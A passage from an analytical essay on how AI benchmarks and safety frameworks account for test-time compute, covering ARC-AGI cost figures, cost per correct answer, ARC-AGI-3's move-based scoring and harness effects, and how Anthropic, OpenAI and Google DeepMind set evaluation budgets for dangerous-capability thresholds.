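| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | $2.02 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | $7.17 | $7.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | $12.86 |

Of these four, only GPT-5.2 Pro is off the frontier, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for less money. The choice among the other three depends on how much each additional solved puzzle is worth. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $21 per additional puzzle solved, and moving from there to Gemini 3 Deep Think costs about $176 per additional puzzle.

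Luck affects these figures too. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. *TraceBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the cause of a change in time-series data, plots the average of five runs, with bars showing the spread in accuracy and cost.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these projects, covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, at a total cost of about $40,000. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Setting a model to reason more did not raise its accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But the higher setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, compared with about 56,000 in each of the o3 preview's samples, so these comparisons provide little evidence about very heavy computation.

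### Giving every system the same budget

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* limits each test run to $10,000, or $100 a puzzle on a set of 100. ARC Prize leaves runs that cost more off its leaderboard. It currently estimates that testing the o3 preview at its high setting cost $456,000, about 46 times the limit.

The limit in ARC Prize's contests is much tighter. In 2025 each entry got about $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or 42 cents a task, and could not call outside models over the internet. Contestants had to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within this limit to win the $700,000 Grand Prize. The best entry scored 24%, and Chollet and colleagues put its cost at 20 cents a task.

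Since every entry runs on the same type of chip for the same maximum time, a change in token prices can't alter the ranking. But the hardware also limits the size of the model, and therefore how much information it can store. The contest entries that Vahdati and colleagues compared by size had between 660 million and 8 billion parameters. On a different hidden set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% at 23 cents a task, which would fit the contest's budget at retail prices, though the rules exclude it. The winning 24% is therefore a result for small, downloadable systems rather than the highest score possible for 20 cents a task.

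Neither limit covers training. Under the testing policy, a submission may build on models that cost any amount to train.

### Cost per correct answer

Anyone who wants one number can ask how much a correct answer costs on average. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this for a model m and a problem p as

v(m, p) = C / R

where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs 50 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer takes four attempts on average and costs $2. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. Erol and colleagues also estimate what a human expert would charge, so that the cheapest available option always has a finite price.

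The formula divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate on each problem separately, which matters for judging generality because a model that can't solve some problems at all gets a higher cost. Suppose that a specialist model and an all-round model both charge $1 per attempt and score 50% on a test. The specialist always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while the all-rounder has an even chance on every problem. Dividing $1 by the overall score would give $2 for both. When the formula is applied to each problem, the all-rounder still costs $2 throughout, but the specialist costs $1 on half of the problems and an infinite amount on the others. If a human expert solves those for $10 each, the specialist's average is $5.50 per problem, compared with $2 for the all-rounder.

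In one set of experiments, heavy computation saved money on hard problems but wasted it on easy ones. On two-digit addition, o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. On the 2024 AIME, where a human expert could be used instead of the model on any problem, the average cost was $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with the small model. Common ways of spending more on a given model, such as taking a majority vote over its answers or having it revise them, rarely justified their cost.

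The formula, cost per attempt divided by success rate, leaves out the cost of recognising a correct answer. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries costs $10 per correct answer, the same as a system that costs $10 per attempt and is always right. But the buyer of the 1-cent attempts also has to find the right answer among about 999 wrong ones.

A single number that combines score and cost also doesn't show how much a system can solve. Gemini 3 Flash Preview cost a tenth as much per correct answer as Claude Opus 4.6 but failed twice as many puzzles. A buyer with thousands of similar puzzles may accept that, but someone asking how general the systems are will want to know about the failures.

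### The same run at different prices

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al.) recommends measuring cost in dollars when deciding which system to buy, but not when comparing models scientifically. A scientific measurement shouldn't change when a provider changes its prices, and large providers may have lower costs for reasons unrelated to the model.

The o3 preview shows how unstable dollar figures can be. OpenAI never sold this version, so every estimate of its cost borrows the token price of some other model. At the high setting it used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, and dividing each estimate by that number gives the token price behind it:

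| Estimate for the high setting | Cost per puzzle | Implied price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, December 2024 | about $3,400 | $60 |
| ARC Prize, March 2025, using o1-pro's price | up to $30,000 | $526 |
| *ARC-AGI-2* | $20,000 | $351 |
| ARC Prize, December 2025, using o3-pro's price | $4,560 | $80 |

The first two figures appear in Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, and the third in the *ARC-AGI-2* paper. The price estimate also affects whether a run is within the $10,000 limit set by the rules. At ARC Prize's current estimate, the low setting cost $2,680 for 100 puzzles. At the $200 a puzzle that ARC Prize used in March 2025, the same run would have cost $20,000.

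One row of ARC Prize's table still seems to use the older price. It lists the low setting's run on 400 public puzzles at $66,772, or about $600 per million tokens, while the other rows work out at $80 per million. At that rate, the run would cost about $8,900. ARC Prize put it at $6,677 at launch. In the current table, each public puzzle appears to have cost six times as much as each hidden one.

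Kapoor and colleagues propose publishing token counts as well as dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the cost at any token price. ARC Prize published token counts for o3, which is why these discrepancies are easy to find.

Even when a model is sold to the public, its price can differ from the provider's cost. ARC Prize uses retail prices, which may include a profit or a subsidy. The price of the released version of o3 fell by 80% after its launch, according to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper, so its place on a cost chart could improve fivefold with no change in the model. Price cuts create the same problem for a definition of generality with a dollar limit. Researchers sometimes use retail prices for computing that they didn't buy at retail. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), for example, reports experiments with open-weight models on the researchers' own chips but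 estimates the cost from the developers' list prices.

Cost per task leaves out the cost of preparing an agent, which includes work on its prompts as well as training. Kapoor and colleagues spent extra effort finding shorter prompts for questions that require several Wikipedia searches. These prompts cut the cost per use by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with a Llama model at similar accuracy, but the savings covered the cost of finding them only after 1,350 tasks.

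### What a person costs

The human cost figure is no more reliable. ARC Prize's figure of $17 a task comes from paying each tester $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. The attendance fees alone come to between $7 and $9 for each of the 8,277 test grids that people solved in 515 sessions. ARC Prize set these fees to encourage attendance, since only 70% of those who registered turned up.

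The human cost is lower still if people are paid only for the minutes they spend on a task. Vahdati and colleagues estimate 30 to 60 cents for a puzzle that takes one or two minutes at median wages. ARC Prize's testers spent a median of 2.2 minutes on each ARC-AGI-2 task they solved, which would cost about 66 cents at the same rate.

Whether Gemini 3 Deep Think is cheaper than a person depends on which of these figures is used for the human cost. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $13.62 a task. That is less than the $17 ARC Prize paid people per task, but about three to seven times the $2 to $5 that ARC Prize thinks is possible, and about 20 times the wages for 2.2 minutes of work.

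On ARC-AGI-1, some systems now cost less than people by any of these estimates. Vahdati and colleagues write that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much as people for comparable performance, but their data include Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored 84.7% for 17 cents. Online workers averaged 77% on the public version of the test.

### Tokens, operations, energy and time

Counting tokens removes prices from the comparison, but it favours large models, which do more computation per token. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tests, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy against tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy against dollars in only one. Kapoor and colleagues also found that providers count tokens in different ways.

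Measuring compute in FLOPs would account for a model's size if developers disclosed that size. When Mistral released a model in 2024, it published a chart that used active parameters as a proxy for cost. On that chart, its earlier Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B, although one provider charged twice as much for it. *AI Agents That Matter* points out that the chart misled buyers, but active parameters indicate the amount of computation better than price does.

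Energy is a physical quantity that can be compared between brains and AI systems, but providers seldom publish it for individual tasks, and estimates can be badly wrong. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that a person uses 2,400 joules per puzzle (20 watts for two minutes) and that AI systems use a million to ten million times more. Even the low end of that range is about 670 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $130 of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. No provider could sell a solution for $1.88 if the electricity cost that much, so the estimate can't hold for the newer models in their survey.

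Users notice elapsed time, but a developer can shorten it by running attempts in parallel, as OpenAI did with the o3 preview. Elapsed time is also hard to measure fairly. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran its tests on hundreds of machines at once, and providers limit how many requests they accept, so the recorded times include waits that an ordinary user wouldn't experience.

### How fast the cost falls

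In December 2024, the o3 preview cost about $4,500 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher at about $12 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues attribute this 390-fold fall in cost mainly to fewer parallel attempts.

The o3 preview cost $4,560 a puzzle at its high setting and $26.80 at its low setting, a 170-fold difference that comes from making 1,024 attempts instead of six. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $11.64 a puzzle, which is lower than the low setting by only another factor of 2.3, but it scored much higher, at 90.5% compared with 75.7%.

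GPT-5.2 Pro was also expensive for such a score. Gemini 3 Flash Preview beat the o3 preview's low setting by nine points at 17 cents, about 1/158 of the cost. Cutting the number of attempts from six to one could explain at most a sixfold saving, leaving a factor of about 26 unexplained. Smaller models, shorter reasoning, lower prices and more training on similar puzzles could all have contributed, but only some of these improve how a system solves a new problem.

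Other comparisons show costs falling rapidly too. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to a hard mathematical question roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. The Decoder reported in 2025 that o4-mini scored about 21% on ARC-AGI-1 for five cents a puzzle, while the older o1-pro cost about $11 a puzzle for a comparable score.

Token prices have not fallen as steadily. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 in September 2025 and, according to *TraceBench*, $25 for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's price rose from $10 for GPT-5 to $30 for GPT-5.5. A newer model can cost more per token but less per task if it uses fewer tokens, so token prices are a poor guide to the cost of solving problems.

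### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

Falling costs on a fixed set of puzzles don't show how costs change as systems take on harder work. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tracks progress on harder work with a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost per hour of human work replaced was rising as horizons grew.

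METR told Ord that it couldn't simply supply the costs of its tests. It wants to know the best a model can do at any price, so it runs a model until its performance levels off, and sometimes long after. Total spending can therefore be many times what the result required. Ord instead used a METR chart of time horizon against spending.

On this chart, human software engineers cost about $120 an hour at best, and an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves flatten, so their cost per hour of human work rises on longer tasks. For o3, it rose from $40 at the model's most economical point to $350 for the longest tasks within its horizon. For Grok 4, it rose from 40 cents to $13. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

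This comes close to the comparison that critics of heavy computation need, because it shows a system's costs rising faster than a person's as the work gets longer. Ord acknowledges that the human line is straight partly because human time defines the length of a task. Ord also suspected that the OpenAI figures were too high, because METR had estimated them from the price of o1.

More basically, critics object that Ord divides a spending limit by a time horizon. Suppose a model usually solves two-hour tasks for $1 and can solve some eight-hour tasks for $10. Raising the limit from $1 to $10 adds the eight-hour successes, which lengthen the model's estimated horizon. If the new horizon is two hours, Ord's method gives $5 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost 50 cents an hour. The curves are good evidence that each model eventually stops benefiting from more spending, but weaker evidence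 for Ord's conclusion that hourly costs are rising from one generation of models to the next.

### The computing behind the mathematical proofs of 2026

These methods work only if developers disclose how much computing they used. In 2026 AI systems solved many long-standing problems in mathematics, but their developers disclosed little about the cost.

In the summer, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. It gave a cost figure for them, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported as less than $2,000 per problem, while Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported it as $2,000 in total, so the two readings could differ by a factor of ten. As with the o3 preview, the figure is based on another model's token price, in this case GPT-5.6 Sol's.

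Willison noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Under Erol and colleagues' formula, those failures would raise the cost per proof. If each attempt costs $2,000 and one problem in ten yields a proof, the cost per proof is $20,000.

Less is known about the cost of the most famous result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Binder (2026) says in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Alpöge worked with internal Claude models, which have no retail price. Alpöge had not disclosed how much computing they used, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). That title's claim is plausible, but it is a guess without a figure for the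 computing used.

The length of the proof doesn't show how much computation it took to find. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the unreleased written version is 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. At 500 words a page, that is 30 million words, fewer than the o3 preview produced for a single grid puzzle at its high setting. Generating that much text once would cost about $1,000 at Claude Opus 4.6's price. With failed approaches and discarded drafts included, the total computation could have been thousands of times greater, or only slightly greater.

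Even if the cost were published, there would be no human price to compare it with. Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for more than 160 years without an accepted proof, so nobody can say what a person would have charged for one.

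## ARC-AGI-3 and the choice to count actions instead of computation

Benchmark designers can avoid most of the trouble with prices by leaving computation out of the score and counting something that outsiders can observe. ARC Prize did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that it launched in March 2026. A system's score depends on how many moves it makes compared with people, and the amount of computation it uses between moves does not affect the score.

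### The games

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, ARC Prize tells AI systems that they are playing a game and should try to win, but not what the rules are or what counts as winning. The player has to find out what each control does, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it.

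Every game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones combine rules the player has already seen. ARC Prize simulated random play to check that luck alone wouldn't get a system far. It published 25 of the games and keeps the others hidden, using 55 to test commercial models and 55 for its contest.

About ten members of the public tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. It therefore says that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true of the group but not of a typical person. In the results that accompany ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Across the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the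 ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on these games.

### How the score works

Each level that a system completes earns

level score = (baseline moves / system's moves)²

The baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed the level, so on hard levels, where weaker players get stuck, it reflects the better players. The score is the square of the baseline divided by the system's moves. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 10 earns 100%, one that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Without the squaring, a system could take twice the baseline and still earn half credit, which ARC Prize considered too generous.

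A system that beats the baseline can score more than 100% on a level, up to a cap. The text of the ARC-AGI-3 paper puts the cap at 115%, but the printed formula applies a limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's current *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the level score itself at 115%. A system reaches that cap by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score.

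A game's score is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. The score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, a system that completes only the first four levels gets at most 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it takes.

ARC Prize changed these rules in April 2026. The baseline had been the second-best player's performance, but in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make that impossible to match. Scores had been capped at 100% per level, so a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still fell short of a perfect score. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

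They also let a system score 100% while falling short of the median person on some levels, because surplus credit on other levels can make up the difference. A system that earns 115% on each of the first four levels of a five-level game can use almost 20% more moves than people on the last level and still get 100%. ARC Prize's statement that a system with 100% has matched or beaten the median person on every level is therefore no longer strictly true.

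### Why ARC Prize counts moves

ARC Prize gives three reasons for using actions as its only measure of efficiency. Blind trial and error takes many actions, so the score penalises it. Fewer actions also mean the player collected less data and took fewer risks of losing progress. Finally, an action is the same thing for a person and a machine, unlike a token or a watt.

None of these reasons explains how counting actions could also measure computation, although *ARC-AGI-3* lists computation among the resources that the single measure is supposed to cover. A system can think for a second or a month before acting and get the same score. ARC Prize distinguished the two more clearly in its September report on GPT-6 Astra, where it wrote that cost efficiency measures the computing resources a system uses, while action efficiency measures how much experience of the environment it needs.

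The scoring therefore largely reflects the view that experience matters and computation doesn't. Chollet's formula is similar, but it also penalises relevant prior knowledge, which a count of moves can't detect. A model may need few moves because it practised on a million similar games during training. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by making the hidden games different from the public ones and keeping systems designed for the benchmark off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

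Moves are also a rough measure of experience. One player might learn the rules in 10 moves and then take an inefficient 50-move route to the goal, while another explores for 50 moves and then finishes in 10. They get the same score, though the first player learned from much less experience. Better planning can raise the score as much as faster learning can, and extra computation helps most with planning.

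ARC Prize still takes computation into account. It plots cost against score on its leaderboard. Because testing leading models can cost tens of thousands of dollars, it also stops a system that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

At the launch in March, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are the software that presents the game to the model and manages its memory. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort in each:

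| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once leading models understand a game, they usually play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games they could solve.

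In the standard harness, maximum reasoning effort scored 27.5 points higher than no reasoning effort and cost about half as much, although higher scores usually require more spending. With the adapter, every increase in effort lowered the cost. This is probably because a model that reasons less wastes more moves, and every move costs money. OpenAI says that its tokenizer turns each grid cell into about one token, so reading a new 4,096-cell grid costs about 4 cents at Astra's launch price of $10 per million input tokens. Rereading the earlier history costs extra. The reasoning effort setting is therefore a poor guide to a system's total computation.

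The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempt, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished. Before the bonus, Astra cost 27 times as much as a person. But people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games. If they finished the hidden games at the same rate, each finished game would cost about $35 with the bonus, and Astra would cost about ten times that. It isn't clear whether the hidden games were equally hard. ARC Prize describes them as significantly harder than the public ones in the ARC-AGI-3 paper, but describes the semi-private set as easier in its testing policy from November.

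All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 that the same policy allows per run. ARC Prize still said on its leaderboard page that it showed only systems below that limit.

Later models have done slightly better. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, according to ARC Prize. It needed the adapter to do so, and scored 70.3% in the standard harness (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Its tokens cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). At the new prices, repeating the 99.9% run would cost about $15,000, or less if the run relied heavily on stored input, whose price fell by 60%.

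Much smaller budgets can also produce high scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on a single graphics processor in nine hours. If such a processor rents for $2 an hour, the run cost $18. The entry used a freely available language model that kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs for each game. Frieder had designed the system for this contest and compressed the model to fit the hardware, so some of the saving came from work done beforehand. The contest games also differed from the ones Astra played. Still, playing most of these games well clearly doesn't require heavy spending at test time.

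### What the harness changed

OpenAI had examined the effect of memory in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model could see a list of recent moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

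ARC Prize's tests of Astra showed the same thing on a smaller scale. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level in both harnesses, and it used 49% fewer tokens on them with the adapter. Part of the computation in the standard harness therefore went into recovering lost reasoning.

People disagree about which result better describes the model. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where it must decide for itself what to write down. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%. It argues that the higher score belongs to an assembled system and not to the model alone.

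The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their reasoning from one click to the next. OpenAI states in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the two settings were not designed for ARC-AGI-3. They therefore differ from harnesses that contain strategies for particular games. In one early test, a harness built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a different one. Such a harness supplies some of the insight that the benchmark is meant to test, whereas memory adds no information about the game.

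### Unlimited rehearsal

If only actions count, a system can simulate the game any number of times before making a move. Suppose that a level has four controls and that the shortest solution takes ten moves. A system that knows the rules could simulate all 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible sequences and then play one that works. It would get the same score as a person who saw the route at once. ARC Prize's claim that its measure penalises brute force therefore holds only when the system tries out the moves in the game itself.

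Some systems do rehearse in this way. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against earlier moves and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this harness and 13% with the official one. However, whenever a model scored below 80 on a game, the researchers reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. This breaks the principle of counting every move on first contact, because the total leaves out the moves from the discarded run.

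In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and Astra did something similar. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and compared the programs' predictions with what happened on screen. ARC Prize cautioned that the human testers had no such tools, so these results reflect the model and its tools together.

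But rehearsal works only if the system has the rules right, and it can learn the rules only by playing. If it thinks a key pushes a block when the key pulls it, its plans will be wrong no matter how many games it simulates. Extra computation can help a system learn more from each observation, but it can't supply observations the system never made. A low move count is therefore good evidence that the system worked out an unfamiliar game from little experience, even if it wasted computation planning its route.

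Astra's results also suggest that long deliberation wasn't responsible for most of its score. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% with the adapter, 1.9 points below its score at maximum effort. This run doesn't show that Astra used little computation, because the model could still do some reasoning in its replies and the run was the most expensive of the six with the adapter. But it does make a huge hidden search before each move an unlikely explanation for the score.

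The scoring doesn't count people's thinking either, but this is only a partial defence, because people had about 20 minutes per game and got a bonus for each one they finished. That gave them more reason to save time than moves, so many probably clicked to see what would happen when they could have stopped to think. People told to use as few moves as possible might have set a much lower baseline. Astra averaged half the human number of moves, which is impressive but may overstate how much faster it learned.

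Rehearsal also takes little computation only while the solutions are short. With four controls, there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of 40 moves, so a system that searched blindly would run out of computation on the longer levels, even though the score doesn't count computation. Counting moves can't reveal such a search, but comparing the tokens a model uses on each level with the minutes people need could.

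### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the benchmark can measure little further improvement. ARC Prize accepted that Astra had beaten people on its measure of action efficiency and called the result meaningful progress towards generalization. But it declined to call the model AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reported.

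ARC Prize's stated reason was that the games are narrow, and it had already said at launch that a top score would not prove a system was AGI. Much of what people do has no fixed rules or definite end. A scientist choosing a research question, for example, has no final screen to reach and may not know what a good answer would look like.

Gary Marcus reached a similar conclusion in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He welcomed the model's use of compact symbolic descriptions of each game but said nobody knew how robust this ability was. He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer.

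Neither ARC Prize nor Marcus relied on the cost. This is surprising for ARC Prize, given the weight it puts on efficiency. If a system had to use as little money or energy as people do, Astra would have failed, and no argument about scope would have been needed.

ARC Prize may have thought that one good reason was enough. Its actions since suggest that it considers breadth the larger gap. Faisal says that ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Reducing the cost of playing the existing games to a dollar each would not bring a system closer to passing that test.

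## How safety frameworks and laws treat test-time compute

Cost played no part in ARC Prize's decision not to call Astra an AGI, but it matters a great deal to people who assess whether a model is dangerous. If a model can help someone carry out an attack for $5,000 of computation, a risk assessor wants to know who has $5,000 and would spend it that way, and how soon the same help will cost $50. The assessor doesn't need to decide whether an expensive success shows generality.

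Successes that critics of heavy computation would dismiss can therefore count fully in a safety assessment. Paying $4,560 to solve a grid puzzle makes no sense because the solution is worth nothing, but a criminal gang might consider the same price a bargain for a way into a bank's network, whether the model found it by insight or by trying ten thousand things. Benchmarks also average over many tasks, while an attacker may need only one success and can spend the whole budget on getting it.

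McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they argue that a test at a single compute budget can't show both what well-resourced actors could do and how accessible a capability is. In their view, results at high budgets help show the first, and results at low budgets help show the second.

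### How companies define dangerous capabilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, known as capability thresholds. All three frameworks define most thresholds by what a model would enable someone to do, and they usually describe that person's resources in words rather than dollar amounts.

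Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers new kinds of weapons and "a well-resourced team", such as a program with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. Taken literally, the two thresholds imply very different test budgets, since the well-resourced team could spend a thousand times as much on computation as the people with basic backgrounds. Anthropic doesn't draw this conclusion in the policy.

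OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases such a model. A "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. The framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI said it was still the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI considers cost when it chooses which risks to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not have been caused with existing tools at that scale, by those people or "for that cost". A harm can therefore count as net new even if the model only makes it much cheaper to cause.

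Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors". The April version added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less than severe harm.

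Two of the companies set an explicit limit on running costs, but only for models that automate AI research:

| Company | What the model must be able to do | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers | "within a factor of 5" |
| Google DeepMind | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |
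| OpenAI (Critical level) | Outdo human research scientists, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | None |

If a system could do all of Anthropic's research at 20 times what the staff cost, a fourfold price cut would bring it within the limit. This dependence on price is awkward for a definition of generality, but it makes sense for a risk threshold, because a company can run many more automated researchers when they are cheap.

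Neither company relies on the cost limit alone. Anthropic also considers its threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Google DeepMind has a separate level for models that have already helped speed up AI progress substantially. A very expensive system could meet either criterion if it was good enough for the company to use despite its cost.

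### How much an evaluation has to spend

None of the three frameworks sets a number of tokens, dollars or attempts for evaluations.

OpenAI gives the fullest instructions. Its evaluations should approximate everything that the adversary in a given scenario could get out of the model. Evaluators use "the highest-capability tier of system settings", a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds (harnesses). An attacker could still use more compute by running the model a thousand times at the highest setting and choosing among the results, much as the o3 preview did with its 1,024 samples. OpenAI says that its methods approximate the high end of what it expects attackers to do, which may or may not include this kind of repeated sampling.

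Google DeepMind is the only one of the three to name test-time compute. Its evaluators "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with a model as well as the model itself. The evaluators decide how much is "appropriate". Google DeepMind also acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into bringing out dangerous abilities than its evaluators do, and says that evaluations should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to put in significantly more effort and can use its own progress as evidence. This seems reasonable, since the groups that can afford the most compute for AI research are mostly the leading developers.

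Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, but says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its current policy has no rule about budgets or about elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. The original 2023 policy mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, which the 2026 rewrite does not include.

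Anthropic had not always followed the stricter rules. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists several shortcomings from the policy's first year, including evaluations that lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the evaluator draws several samples and keeps the best one. Anthropic thought it was unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models as a result. It could admit to a specific lapse because the policy had made specific demands, and outsiders would find it harder to identify a similar lapse under the current text.

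The frameworks are also vague about budgets larger than the ones evaluators test. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and says it takes this uncertainty into account, but doesn't say how. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn if a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This safety buffer could cover growth in test-time compute, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how large the buffer is. Anthropic found that it couldn't predict its sixfold buffer with any confidence and stopped requiring one.

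AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 research briefing, lists as an open question whether evaluators can estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, so it would be unfair to blame the companies for lacking a formula for this. But they could still test a model at several compute budgets and publish all the scores, and none of the frameworks requires this.

### When only the budget grows

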